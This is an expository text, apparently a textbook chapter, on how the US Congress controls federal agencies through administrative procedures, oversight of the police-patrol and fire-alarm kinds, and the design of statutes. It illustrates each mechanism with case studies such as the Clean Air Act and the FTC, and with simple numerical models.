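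### Why correction afterwards falls short

The argument starts from the difficulty of undoing bureaucratic drift. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), point out that lawmakers usually cannot restore their bargain even when they all want a correction, because what they can agree on depends on the existing policy, which the agency has changed. In the workplace chemical example, the president would have vetoed a return to the agreed 4 even if the agency had gone all the way to 9.

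The coalition behind a law can change too. Suppose a committee chair and one colleague outvote a third legislator to pass a bill, and the agency then carries out a different policy. The best bill the chair can now pass may be one that only the third legislator will support with him. That bill would leave the chair and his first colleague worse off than under their original law.

The main case in the 1989 article is the Clean Air Act. Amendments in 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air quality standards. The EPA concluded that regions with air cleaner than the standards required could let it get dirtier, up to the national limit. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued, and in 1972 a federal judge ordered the EPA to reject state plans that allowed clean air to deteriorate significantly. The EPA issued rules to prevent such deterioration in 1974.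 The Nixon administration proposed removing the requirement, and the House and Senate disagreed about how strict it should be. In 1977 Congress enacted rules much like the EPA's.

McCubbins and colleagues think the House did not want to go back. Strict limits on new plants in clean regions discouraged industry from leaving the old manufacturing districts, which had many votes in the House. But the case shows a lost bargain only if the judge misread the 1970 law. He relied partly on a Senate committee report that referred to the "continued maintenance" of clean air. McCubbins and colleagues reply that Congress would hardly have argued for five years over something it had intended all along. That is reasonable, but Congress may have left the point open in 1970, in which case there was no bargain on it to restore.

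### Warning and delay

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), a federal agency that wants to issue a rule must normally publish a proposal, invite written comments and explain its final decision. Without this process, known as notice and comment, an agency could prepare a policy in secret and announce it once it had supporters ready to defend it. Notice gives affected groups time to alert legislators while the old policy is still in force. Legislators can then intervene, for example with a spending rider that stops work on the rule.

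Some statutes require more, as the food and drug law does for certain rules. The agency must hold a trial-like hearing with cross-examination and support its decision with substantial evidence. Critics have long complained that these requirements cause delay. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast think legislators accept the delay because it hinders every departure from the bargain, and because they can agree to it before any of them knows whom a particular departure would favour.

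Procedures can also make departures from the bargain too burdensome to attempt. The same three scholars, writing as McNollgast, model this in *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1999). They divide the burden of procedure into a part that applies to every rule and a part that grows as a rule moves away from the bargain, because the agency needs more evidence to defend it in court.

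Suppose the lawmakers' bargain is a rule of 4 and the agency wants 9. Let P measure how demanding the procedures are. The agency's loss is the square of the rule's distance from 9, plus P for every point by which the rule exceeds 4, so it chooses 9 − P/2. Suppose the lawmakers' loss is the square of the rule's distance from 4, plus 2 for each unit of P, because the procedures slow rules they want as well as those they don't.

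The coalition's best choice is P = 6, which brings policy down to 6. Its total loss is then 4 + 12 = 16, compared with 25 if it imposed no procedures. Moving policy to 4 would take P = 10 and raise the total loss to 20, so the coalition accepts some drift. If the agency wanted 5, even a small amount of procedure would increase the coalition's loss. The model therefore predicts few procedures where the agency shares the coalition's aims, and heavier ones as their aims diverge.

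### Stacking the deck

Legislators usually know whose interests they want an agency to consider, even if they do not know what limit on a chemical they will want in ten years. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argue that legislators therefore "stack the deck" by giving favoured groups an advantage in the agency's proceedings.

Much of the advantage that procedures can give an industry comes from information. An agency with a good research budget and lenient review by the courts can disregard what the industry tells it. But if the agency has little money and must produce substantial evidence for every rule, it will depend on the industry, which often holds most of the evidence.

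Rights to sue can help groups with less money. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1970 allowed any person to sue the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty. Environmental groups could use this right without showing the kind of financial loss a factory owner could easily show.

Legislators can also give a group a defender inside the government. The 1970 law made car manufacturers guarantee pollution controls for five years or 50,000 miles, and independent mechanics feared that owners would have to use the manufacturers' dealers for repairs. In 1976 the House proposed to cut the guarantee to 18 months or 18,000 miles. The EPA could have restored the longer period only with the agreement of the Federal Trade Commission, which was worried about competition in car repairs. The bill did not mention the mechanics, but it would have given them an ally with a veto. The Senate preferred to keep the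 long guarantee and have the commission study the problem.

### How the burden of proof changes the outcome

Suppose a law is meant to keep dangerous substances off the market. Tests of 100 substances show that 30 are safe and 10 are dangerous, but are inconclusive for the other 60. Although the goal and the evidence are the same, 30 substances go on sale if manufacturers must prove safety, and 90 if the agency must prove danger.

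US law treats drugs in the first way and has treated existing chemicals in the second. Before selling a new drug, a company must show that it is safe and, since 1962, that it works. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let companies keep selling chemicals already in use unless the EPA could show an unreasonable risk. Peter Huber's *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers* (1983) pointed out that the EPA was supposed to screen major new chemicals but only set standards for old ones, and that much of risk regulation made the same distinction. Companies with products already on the market gain from this arrangement and can lobby for it when Congress writes the law, while the makers of future products often don't exist yet.

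The asbestos case shows how heavy the EPA's burden of proof was. After about ten years of preparation, the EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989. A federal appeals court annulled most of the ban in 1991 despite strong evidence that asbestos causes cancer, partly because the EPA had not shown that less burdensome measures would be inadequate. The EPA did not complete another ban on an existing chemical under that part of the law until Congress had rewritten it in 2016. The burden of proof cannot explain the whole difference in how strictly the government controls drugs and industrial chemicals, because the two differ in many other ways.

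The burden of proof matters less if one side can gain from delay. Under US pesticide law, the manufacturer has to justify keeping a product on the market. But it could demand a trial-like hearing before the EPA cancelled the product's registration, and could usually keep selling the product in the meantime. *Regulating Pesticides* (1993), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on agency procedure, concluded that the EPA could not do its job without major procedural changes, and proposed abolishing the right to such hearings.

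### Recreating the politics of the original law

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast also expect legislators to recreate the conflicts behind a statute in the agency's political environment, so that each party to the bargain still has someone to defend its share. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments created a National Commission on Air Quality to study the law's effects. Its eleven members included the chair and senior minority member of each of the two committees that wrote the law, and no more than a third could have an interest in a regulated business. The amendments also required the EPA to explain any important difference between a proposed rule and the advice of its scientific reviewers or the National Academy of Sciences.

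The two chambers fought over such details because they expected them to affect policy. Senator Frank Moss of Utah, a state with many national parks, wanted to delay the new rules on clean regions until the commission had reported, but the Senate rejected his amendment 63 to 31. The Justice Department represented the EPA in court, and the House wanted the EPA to represent itself because the department was close to the president and could decline to defend a rule he disliked. The department stayed in charge, but the EPA's lawyers gained a formal role in planning cases.

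If this design works, policy should change with the wishes of the favoured groups, without new legislation. McCubbins and his colleagues call this an "autopilot". They do not see such change as a failure of control, since legislators object to drift only when it harms their own constituents.

### Procedures as a source of information

De Figueiredo, Spiller and Urbiztondo offered a more modest account in *An Informational Perspective on Administrative Procedures* (1999). In their model, procedures get interest groups to reveal information but do not guarantee that any group will get the policy it wants.

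For example, suppose a lax rule is worth 6 to a manufacturer, whether or not its chemical is dangerous. The agency requires a study that will survive cross-examination. Such a study costs 2 if the chemical is harmless, but 9 if the chemical is dangerous and the manufacturer has to hide it. Only manufacturers of harmless chemicals will submit a study, so the agency can infer that a chemical is harmless if it receives one and dangerous if it doesn't.

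If the agency accepted unsupported claims, every manufacturer would say its chemical was harmless and the agency would learn nothing. If the hearing were so elaborate that it added 5 to the cost, even a manufacturer with a harmless chemical would have to spend 7 to gain 6, so no manufacturer would take part and the agency would again learn nothing. The best procedure is demanding enough to deter false claims but not so expensive that it deters honest ones.

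Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, raise the same difficulty for legislators who rely on outsiders to tell them what an agency is doing. Anyone who reports to a legislator can mislead her, so what she can learn depends on what she knows about that person's motives. Giving outsiders a right to comment therefore helps her little unless she has reason to believe them, for example because they would be penalized for lying or have interests close to her own.

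If the facts go against a favoured group, the deck-stacking account implies that procedures should still help it. Under the informational account, procedures may lead the agency to rule against the group, and legislators may be content with that.

### Why Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act

McNollgast asks why the APA took ten years to pass if it was as uncontroversial as the usual accounts suggest. Legal scholars have usually described it as a restatement of principles of fairness that courts had already developed. Walter Gellhorn, who had worked on the reform, recalled that it passed without a recorded vote or any sign of dissent.

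Roosevelt's supporters in Congress, the New Deal Democrats, resisted procedural limits on agencies in the 1930s. They trusted his appointees and feared the courts, which issued more than 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws within two years of his taking office. In 1940 Republicans and southern Democrats passed the Walter-Logan bill, which would have imposed strong limits, but Roosevelt vetoed it.

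By 1946 Roosevelt was dead and the Democrats expected to lose the White House in 1948. A Republican president could have undone much of the New Deal just by appointing agency heads who opposed it. Roosevelt had appointed eight of the nine Supreme Court justices and 184 lower-court judges, so procedures enforced by the courts would now protect New Deal policy. McNollgast therefore interpret the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) as a defence against coalitional drift, though they accept that it also served ideals of fairness.

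Something similar happened in 1981, when the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency had not given adequate reasons, and sent the decision back. Procedures that make change difficult protect whatever policy is in force, and in this case the APA protected a rule from the 1970s that the legislators who passed the act had never considered.

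The account must also explain why conservatives voted for the APA when they had a good chance of soon controlling the agencies. McNollgast answers that every member of Congress gained from shifting influence away from the president. George Shepherd, who wrote a detailed history of the act, found that conservatives would have liked stricter controls but did not want to upset a fragile compromise. Both explanations are plausible, but if conservatives had reason to support procedures whether they expected to win or lose the presidency, their support is weak evidence for or against the theory.

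The statistical evidence has a similar gap. McNollgast found that support for New Deal regulation was the main influence on how members voted on the Walter-Logan bill. This is good evidence that in 1940 members cared about how the procedures would affect policy. But New Deal Democrats changed their minds in 1946, and because the APA passed without a recorded vote, we cannot tell which of them changed or compare them with those who did not.

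### Does the theory fit any procedure?

Mashaw objected in *Explaining Administrative Process* (1990) that scholars fit political explanations of this kind to procedures after the fact. Almost any procedure helps someone, so a scholar who already knows the result can usually find a coalition that might have wanted it. A hearing requirement, for example, helps whoever is best at hearings, even if legislators adopted it because they thought hearings were fair.

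The clean air study is open to this objection. In 1970 the House wanted to give the EPA more discretion than the Senate did, and McCubbins, Noll and Weingast take this as a sign that the House wanted strict regulation. In 1977 the House wanted more elaborate procedures for the EPA, and they take this as a sign that it wanted to protect established industry. Both readings may well be right. But if the same chamber's preferences can explain either simple or elaborate procedures, the theory needs independent evidence of those preferences.

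They did look for some, by inferring each chamber's preferences from the states its committee members came from and then comparing the bills. McNollgast's later model also makes the testable prediction that a united government will place few procedural limits on an agency it creates and staffs. Most early New Deal agencies fit this prediction. The main exception was broadcasting, where the Communications Act of 1934 contained detailed procedures, but Congress had taken these from a Republican law of 1927. This is a partial answer to Mashaw. A full answer would need many statutes, with preferences measured before anyone looked at the procedures.

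### Did the intended groups benefit?

Another test of deck-stacking is whom an agency listens to. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined a reform of Medicare's payments to doctors. Congress had ordered a new fee system in 1989, largely to shift money from surgeons and other specialists to primary care doctors. The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, proposed the details and invited comments. If notice and comment stacked the deck, the agency should have responded most to the doctors the reform was meant to help. Balla found that it responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall.

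As Balla acknowledges, this does not show that Congress had little influence over the agency. Congress had already written the main principle of the new system into law, and may have relied on that to protect the doctors it favoured. Legislators may also have wanted the agency to soften the largest cuts, especially if the doctors facing them were complaining to Congress as well. The result also fits the informational account, since doctors who stand to lose have the most reason to point out errors in the new fees. The finding does count against the claim that notice and comment by itself favours the groups a statute is meant to help. Because it gives everyone the same right to comment, it was perhaps never likely to favour one side.

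Neal Woods used a survey of state administrators to study a different set of procedures, the requirements in some states that agencies analyse a rule's costs and benefits, risks or economic impact. Administrators subject to these requirements reported that elected officials had less influence over the content of rules, particularly where a rule had to pass a cost-benefit test. This may be because agencies can use a technical analysis to resist a politician's request. But the survey measures only what administrators believed, and legislators may have imposed these requirements on the agencies that were already hardest to influence.

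### How agencies use procedures themselves

All these accounts treat procedure as something politicians impose on agencies. In *Bending the Rules* (2019), the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter argues that agency officials also use procedure to protect their own proposals, because the law leaves many procedural choices to them. She calls this "procedural politicking".

Officials decide how to write a proposal, so they can bury the contentious part in a long and technical document that few outsiders will finish. They choose, within limits, how long to accept comments, and a short period leaves opponents less time to organise. They also choose when to finish, so an agency whose proposal displeases the current Congress can keep working on it until after an election, or finish a rule quickly while its allies are still in power.

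Potter tested the argument about timing on more than 11,000 rules from about 150 federal bureaus. Agencies tended to slow down when the president, Congress or the courts were likely to oppose them, and to speed up when conditions were better. This evidence is much broader than a single case such as Medicare fees. It weakens the claim that notice and comment reliably gives legislators time to act, because officials who control the timing can give notice when nobody is able to respond.

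The pattern has other possible causes. A rule that powerful politicians dislike will probably attract more comments and need a more careful defence in court, so even an agency with no strategy would take longer to finish it. White House reviewers can also hold up a rule they oppose. Slow rulemaking under a hostile president may therefore reflect his control over the agency as well as its resistance to him.

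Politicians also use the timing of rules to their advantage. In the spring of 2024, agencies hurried to finish major rules early enough that the next Congress could not use the Congressional Review Act's fast procedure to repeal them. President Biden's appointees wanted this at least as much as career officials did. They were trying to protect the administration's policies from its successors, much as McNollgast believes the New Deal Democrats did with the APA.

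## Does monitoring keep agencies in line?

Outsiders can learn what an agency is planning through procedures such as notice and comment, but someone still has to spot when the agency departs from the statute, and legislators have to respond. For decades, scholars who looked for such oversight in Congress found little. Committees seldom held hearings on how agencies carried out the law, and members often knew little about the programmes they funded. Many scholars concluded that Congress neglected oversight.

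### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, replied that these scholars had noticed only one of two kinds of oversight. In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect a sample of an agency's decisions on their own initiative. They read documents, commission studies and question officials to catch and discourage violations. In fire-alarm oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. Such a system includes the right to sue under the Clean Air Act and the local offices where constituents can tell a member of Congress that their benefits have not arrived.

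McCubbins and Schwartz assumed that legislators want credit from people who might support them. A patrol is a poor way to earn it, because staff spend most of their time on decisions that nobody minds and miss most of the decisions that hurt somebody. A complaint brings the legislator someone who will be grateful for help. Relying on complaints is also less work for her. Legislators and their staff have to carry out a patrol themselves, whereas under a fire-alarm system the people who complain watch the agency at their own expense, and agencies and courts do much of the work of settling disputes.

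Vague statutes give legislators another reason to prefer alarms. If a law forbids "unreasonable" risks, staff on patrol may not recognize a violation. Complaints show them which decisions people object to. A Congress that relies on complaints may therefore conduct few inspections and still learn about most of the violations its supporters care about.

### What each method finds

Monitoring can depend a lot on the victims of an agency's violations. Suppose an agency makes 100 decisions, 5 of which violate the statute, and legislative staff need 10 hours to review each one. If they check 20 at random, they spend 200 hours and find one violation on average. About a third of the time, they find none.

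Now suppose the staff wait for complaints. Each violation injures an organised group, such as a trade association with its own lawyers, and the group complains four times in five. Other groups file four complaints about lawful decisions. On average, the staff review eight decisions in 80 hours and find four violations, which takes 20 hours per violation instead of 200.

If the victims are not organised, or do not know that the agency has harmed them, they will not file the four justified complaints. Staff will spend 40 hours on the unfounded ones and find no violations. The random patrol would still have a one-in-five chance of catching any given violation, whoever the victim was.

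Victims often cannot see the harm. Workers exposed to a chemical may fall ill twenty years later and never learn why, while the manufacturer will notice an unnecessarily strict limit at once. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) examined how such uneven information leads to uneven political control in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*. In drug approval, for example, patients injured by a dangerous drug will complain that the regulator approved it, but patients who die waiting for a useful drug rarely know that it could have saved them. A regulator that hears only about the dangerous drugs it approved has reason to be too cautious. In *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk*, Lohmann and Hopenhayn (1998) argue that regulation becomes biased and inconsistent when the overseers' information is crude compared with the problem.

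Sometimes the agency holds the information outsiders would need to monitor it. American police forces often fail to report killings by their officers, and Cook and Fortunato (2022), in *The Politics of Police Data*, attribute this partly to state legislatures' limited capacity for oversight. Legislators may need to do some patrolling before anyone can raise an alarm. They can also order disclosure, as Congress did in 1986 when it required factories to publicly report their releases of toxic chemicals.

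### When to believe a complaint

A complaint may also be false. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) asked when a legislator can learn enough from outsiders to control an agency that knows more than she does. In their companion article's model, an agency proposes replacing an existing policy, and the legislator must accept or reject the proposal without knowing whether it is better for her. An informed outsider tells her that it is better or worse, but may be lying. Someone else may then reveal the truth. She can also spend resources investigating for herself.

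How much a legislator learns from an outside group's complaint depends on whether the group shares her interests. Suppose she thinks a proposal is as likely to harm her constituents as to help them, and a group complains about it. There is a 70 percent chance that the group shares her interests and complains about all harmful proposals and no others. Otherwise, it complains about every proposal. The complaint should raise her estimate that the proposal is harmful from 50 to about 77 percent. If she knew that the group complained about every proposal, she would learn nothing from the complaint.

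A penalty for lying can make even a hostile group informative. Suppose a manufacturer that lies has a 50 percent chance of being caught, and would lose 10 in damage to its reputation if it were. It expects to lose 5 by lying, so it will lie to block a rule that would cost it 6 but not one that would cost it 4. A legislator who hears it complain can infer that either the complaint is true or the manufacturer has more than 5 at stake.

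She can also learn from what people spend. In the model, the agency has to pay to make a proposal, so she can infer that it wants a change large enough to justify the expense. The same reasoning applies to complaints. A group that spends 3 on a formal petition presumably expects to gain at least 3. This shows that the matter is important to the group, but not that the group is right. The expense also deters anyone with less than 3 to lose, even if there are thousands of them.

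Finally, a rival can check the claim. An environmental group has good reason to expose a manufacturer's lie, and a manufacturer that expects this will be more careful. Lupia and McCubbins conclude that legislators can encourage honesty by giving adversaries access to the same proceeding. But if none of these reasons makes complaints credible, and investigating directly would take too much time and effort, the legislator cannot tell good decisions from bad ones, and delegation amounts to abdication.

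Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, thought the model needed more realistic assumptions about the groups that complain. In Lupia and McCubbins's example, these groups' preferences lay between those of Congress and the agency. Bawn pointed out that in regulation the groups usually want more extreme policies than either, because legislators and officials have to balance several interests. Congress also knows roughly what the groups want. It is more likely to be unsure about the effects of the current rules than about the Sierra Club's views on air quality.

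If Bawn is right, some group will object to almost any change, so legislators will learn little from an objection alone. They can learn more when a group speaks against its usual interest, as when a coal association says a pollution limit is too lax. They can also rely on opposing groups to correct each other, but this protection is weakest where only one side is organised, which Bawn considered typical of regulation.

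### When nobody is punished

McCubbins and Schwartz showed that Congress might control agencies without much visible effort, which would make that control hard to prove. Suppose an agency gains 3 from a violation and loses 10 if it is punished. If legislators never detect violations, the agency commits them all and nobody punishes it. If legislators detect 80 percent, the agency expects to lose 8 for each violation, so it obeys, and again nobody punishes it. Scholars call this problem observational equivalence because opposite situations produce the same record of no punishment.

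At a detection rate of 20 percent, the expected punishment is only 2, so the agency keeps breaking the law and legislators punish one violation in five. Punishments become more common as detection improves, but they stop once the rate passes 30 percent because the agency then obeys. A year with many punishments may reflect better or worse control than a year with none. Officials may also obey without being watched because they agree with the law, which also results in no punishments.

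*Rooting Out Waste, Fraud, and Abuse* traces the idea of invisible influence to Morris Ogul, who in 1976 described "latent" congressional influence where critics had seen only inactivity. Researchers can distinguish such influence from neglect by checking whether an agency changes when its overseers' preferences change.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Barry Weingast and Mark Moran tested whether monitoring works by studying the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In the 1970s the commission investigated used-car dealers and undertakers, sued the largest oil and cereal companies, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. In 1979 senators attacked it at hearings, and over the next two years Congress stopped the proceedings on children's advertising and curbed the commission's powers. Many observers thought the agency had been out of control until Congress finally noticed and stepped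 in.

In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), Weingast and Moran argued that the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted. The Senate's consumer affairs subcommittee had held hearings on many of the topics the commission later took up. Michael Pertschuk, who became FTC chairman in 1977, had been chief of staff of the subcommittee's parent committee. Weingast and Moran published the full version of their study in 1983.

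The subcommittee's five most senior members in 1976 had served on it for an average of about ten years, and all of them were gone in 1977. To measure senators' preferences, Weingast and Moran used the ratings that a liberal group, Americans for Democratic Action, gives on a scale from 0 to 100. These ratings alone predicted 82 percent of individual senators' votes on FTC issues. Between 1977 and 1979, the subcommittee's average rating fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. On this account, the confrontation of 1979 happened because new overseers reversed their predecessors' policy.

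Weingast and Moran's statistical evidence covers 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee overseeing the FTC was more liberal, the agency devoted a larger share of its cases to the Truth in Lending Act, which protects borrowers, and a smaller share to the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses. They took this as proof that Congress regularly influenced the agency through budgets, appointments and informal contact with staff. They doubted that tying agencies closer to Congress would help, because the committees already in control could be far from representative of the full chamber.

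The pattern is evidence against the idea that the FTC ignored Congress, but it has other possible explanations. The Truth in Lending Act took effect only in 1969, so the new law may explain part of the change in cases. Public enthusiasm for consumer protection could have influenced both the senators and the commission. President Nixon had also asked the American Bar Association to study the FTC, and after its critical report he appointed chairmen who reorganised the agency.

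The years after 1976 are the most revealing test of the theory and the hardest for it to explain. The subcommittee turned sharply against activism, but the FTC did not follow until Congress punished it. Weingast and Moran attributed the delay to proceedings already under way, and perhaps to Pertschuk's stubbornness. That is plausible, but it means the overseers' informal influence was too weak to stop the commission for about two years.

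Moe criticised this research in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987). According to Wikisum's notes on Moe, he argued that legislators care about oversight only where it can help them win votes, so an agency can drift a long way without provoking any response. Even a complaint that reaches Congress may achieve nothing, because members have more important business. Moe also objected that the theory treats Congress as an agency's only master, although the agency must also satisfy the White House, several committees and factions among its own staff. Studying Congress alone could therefore credit it with changes that others caused.

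Neither side won the argument outright. Weingast and Moran showed that a legislature may control an agency even if it holds few hearings, but Moe showed that a correlation between senators' views and an agency's cases is not enough to establish such control.

### How much Congress watches

Congress now does much more visible oversight than the early critics described. Joel Aberbach, in *Keeping a Watchful Eye* (1990), found that oversight took up about 8 percent of committee meeting days in the first half of 1961 and about a quarter in the first half of 1983. He attributed the growth partly to larger staffs. Steven Balla and Christopher Deering (2013) later classified hearings as police patrols or fire alarms and found that patrols were more common. This is consistent with McCubbins and Schwartz's account, since legislators can answer many complaints with a letter or a telephone call, which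 a count of hearings would miss.

MacDonald and McGrath (2016), in *Retrospective Congressional Oversight and the Dynamics of Legislative Influence over the Bureaucracy*, found that each chamber averaged about 292 days of oversight hearings a year from 1947 to 2010, with a range from 11 to 926. They confirmed earlier findings that a chamber holds more hearings when the other party has the presidency. They also found that when a party that already controlled a chamber won the presidency, the chamber held about 85 more hearing days a year than under longer-lasting unified control, an increase of more than 28 percent.

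One former staff director guessed that every hour of hearings took 100 hours of staff work. If a hearing day lasts four hours, 85 extra days require 34,000 staff hours, which committees could have spent on legislation. MacDonald and McGrath think committees make this effort because a friendly administration will help them undo its predecessor's policies. The surge was larger when the other party had been in power longer. In the House, the expected total rose from about 450 hearing days after one four-year term to more than 625 after twelve years.

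MacDonald and McGrath also found, in data from 1999 to 2011, that committees in these periods concentrated on agencies whose views were close to their own. Much oversight may therefore be a way to give instructions to officials who are willing to follow them, since we would expect hearings that served only to punish to focus on agencies the committees disagreed with. However, MacDonald and McGrath acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that the agencies changed policy in response.

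Hearings are only part of legislative oversight. In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica revealed a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about migrants' deaths. A House committee investigated for more than two years and found that the agency had long known about the misconduct and had punished it leniently. The committee published its findings without holding a hearing on the group, so a count of hearings would not have included the investigation.

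*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin and Moore 2023), which describes that case, measured such work for the House and Senate committees with the broadest investigative powers. Between 1999 and 2021, these two committees held 3,061 oversight hearings, published 744 investigative reports and received 6,248 documents from the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Only about 42 percent of the reports were connected to a hearing. Staff from the two parties wrote 39 percent of the reports together, which does not fit the common view of oversight as a partisan weapon.

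Selin and Moore found little relation between divided government and any of the three activities. This seems to conflict with MacDonald and McGrath's result, but differences between the studies could explain it. Selin and Moore covered only eleven Congresses and two committees, and they counted almost every hearing that was not mainly about a bill, including investigations of private companies. Their result is good evidence that much oversight is routine, but weaker evidence that party conflict has no effect.

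Even so, patrolling may have declined. GAO evaluations are probably the closest thing Congress has to a regular patrol, although members sometimes request them after a complaint. The average number of GAO documents received by the House committee's chair fell from 271 a year at the start of the period to 87 at the end, and in the Senate it fell from 240 to 101. LegBranch's *Does Congress Need a Congressional Oversight Office?* similarly reports Elaine Kamarck's view that Congress still reacts to scandals but has become less willing to look for problems in advance. Selin and Moore suggest a less worrying explanation, that committees can now get more of their information from journalists, scholars and watchdog groups. Those sources are least likely to replace GAO on dull subjects. At a 2011 hearing on whether food contractors overcharged the government, Senator Claire McCaskill remarked on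 the empty seats, although the contracts were worth billions.

Congress also relies on inspectors general, who audit agencies from the inside and report to both Congress and the agency's head. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. This kind of monitoring therefore depends partly on the president, whose agencies the inspectors examine.

### Whether agencies respond

The number of investigations does not show whether they work. Selin and Moore report that earlier research found little evidence that congressional review makes agencies more responsive. Some studies found that review can lead officials to propose more extreme policies or to give ambiguous or inaccurate information. When policy changes, it may take years, and by then the cause is hard to identify.

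Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), is more positive about oversight, concluding that it significantly affects agencies' behaviour. He argues that agencies respond to hearings because legislators might later pass a law punishing them for refusing to change. If so, hearings should have the most effect when the House, Senate and president could agree on a new law, and the least when one of them would protect the agency.

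The effect of hearings is hard to measure because committees choose whom to investigate. If they choose agencies that are ready to cooperate, as MacDonald and McGrath found in periods of newly unified government, some of the changes after a hearing would have happened anyway. But hearings may also influence agencies that never face one. An agency that drops a risky plan because it expects an investigation is not counted among those that changed after a hearing, so comparing agencies with and without hearings could understate the effect of oversight.

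## Do legislatures write tighter statutes when they distrust agencies?

A detailed statute depends less on legislators' attention than oversight does, because a company or union harmed when an agency exceeds its authority can sue even if Congress has lost interest. In the workplace chemical example, a statute that let the agency move policy only one unit from the agreed 4 would have stopped it at 5 instead of 7.

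The tighter text prevents the agency from changing the limit itself. If research later shows that workers need a limit of 6, Congress has to pass a new law. Legislators should be more willing to accept this inflexibility when they distrust the agency. Testing this requires measuring how much discretion a statute leaves, and researchers still disagree about how to do that.

### Making policy or buying it

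Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress, which can settle a policy question itself or delegate it, to a firm that can make a part or buy it. In their account, legislators who settle a question themselves spend time on it, trade favours for their districts, and rely on a committee that may not share the full chamber's aims. If they leave the question to an agency, they may get an answer they dislike. Legislators should therefore add detail to a law until settling the next detail would leave them worse off than delegating it.

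Suppose a bill raises 100 questions, ranked from most to least important. Legislators lose 40 units of utility by settling any one of them in the statute. They lose 100 − n units by leaving question n to the agency, because they care less about the agency's answers further down the list. They will settle about the first 60 questions themselves and delegate the rest. If the agency's aims are further from theirs, so that they lose twice as much on each delegated question, they will settle about the first 80. If the agency's aims are the same as in the first case but the subject is more technical, so that they lose 60 units by settling a question, they will settle only about the first 40.

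These last two results are the ally principle and the uncertainty principle applied to Congress. To the extent that the president controls agencies, Congress should give them less discretion under divided government, when his party does not control both chambers. It should give them more discretion on complex subjects, both because agencies employ more experts and because committee members have less reason to investigate than agency officials do. A committee's findings affect policy only if the full chamber accepts its bill, while officials' rules take effect directly.

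A third prediction is that agencies get more discretion when committees are outliers. If a committee's members want something different from the rest of the chamber, the chamber will trust their bills less and leave more to the executive. The article states this backwards at one point, but its results agree with the prediction as Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) give it in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book *Delegating Powers*.

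### Discretion in 257 laws

Epstein and O'Halloran tested these predictions on 257 important federal laws from 1947 to 1992, most of them from political scientist David Mayhew's list. They used summaries in *Congressional Quarterly* to count each law's major provisions and calculate the share that gave the executive some authority to decide. The average law had 45 major provisions, and the average share was 28.4 percent.

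They then checked each law for fourteen kinds of constraint. About 79 percent of the laws prescribed procedures beyond those of the Administrative Procedure Act, 55 percent required reports, and half limited how much the agency could spend on an activity. Only 12 percent required Congress to approve the agency's decisions before they took effect. The average law contained between four and five of the fourteen kinds, or 31 percent.

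If r is the share of provisions that delegate and k is the number of kinds of constraint, the discretion score is

d = r − r(k/14) = r(1 − k/14).

For example, a law that delegates in 12 of its 40 provisions has an r of 0.30. If it contains seven kinds of constraint, its score is 0.15. The average score was 18.3 percent.

If constraints were unrelated to delegation, these averages would imply a mean score of about 19.6 percent. The actual mean is lower, so laws that delegated more must have tended to contain more kinds of constraint. This fits the claim that Congress rarely delegates without conditions, but part of the relationship is automatic, because a law that delegates nothing has little to constrain.

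Twenty-five laws scored zero, many of them on taxes, Social Security benefits or the minimum wage. Epstein and O'Halloran cite this as evidence against the view that legislators delegate to avoid hard choices, because these subjects are among the most contentious Congress handles. Only nine laws scored above 0.5, and two of those scored the maximum of 1: an appropriation for a programme in the Americas and a 1969 law that let the president choose draftees by lottery.

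Average discretion was highest in the 1960s and fell over the period as a whole. Delegation stayed roughly constant while constraints increased. Epstein and O'Halloran suggest that this explains why Lowi, writing in the late 1960s, feared that Congress was giving its power away, while McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, writing two decades later, saw careful control. But if Congress writes twice as many provisions and still delegates in 28 percent of them, agencies receive twice as many grants of authority. Lowi could reasonably worry about that growth even if average discretion never rose.

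### The effects of party, committees and complexity

The regressions supported all three predictions. The table gives each estimate and the change in discretion it implies, in percentage points.

| Factor | Estimate | Implied change in discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Divided government | −0.04 | 4 points less than under unified government |
| Opposition party's lead in congressional seats | −0.17 to −0.18 | About 1.7 points less for a lead 10 points larger |
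| Committee's distance from its party | 0.27 to 0.39 | 1.6 to 2.3 points more for an increase of one standard deviation |
| Average number of hearings the committee holds | 0.001 | About 2.4 points more for an increase of one standard deviation |

The 4 points for divided government are substantial, equal to more than a fifth of the average law's discretion score of 18.3.

Epstein and O'Halloran looked for outlier committees by comparing the median majority-party member of each House committee with the median member of the whole party, using a liberal-conservative scale based on members' votes. They expected the Agriculture Committee to stand out because it was full of members from farm districts, and it did. Its laws gave the executive a good deal of discretion. On their account, the House was using the executive to limit what the committee could do for farmers.

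The measure of complexity is probably the weakest. Epstein and O'Halloran assume that committees with more complex subjects hold more hearings, but a committee may also hold hearings because its subject is popular or because it oversees many agencies. They found similar results when they used the breadth of a committee's jurisdiction instead, but this is only a partial check because breadth also differs from technical difficulty. Tax law, for example, is narrow but extremely technical, and Congress writes it in detail.

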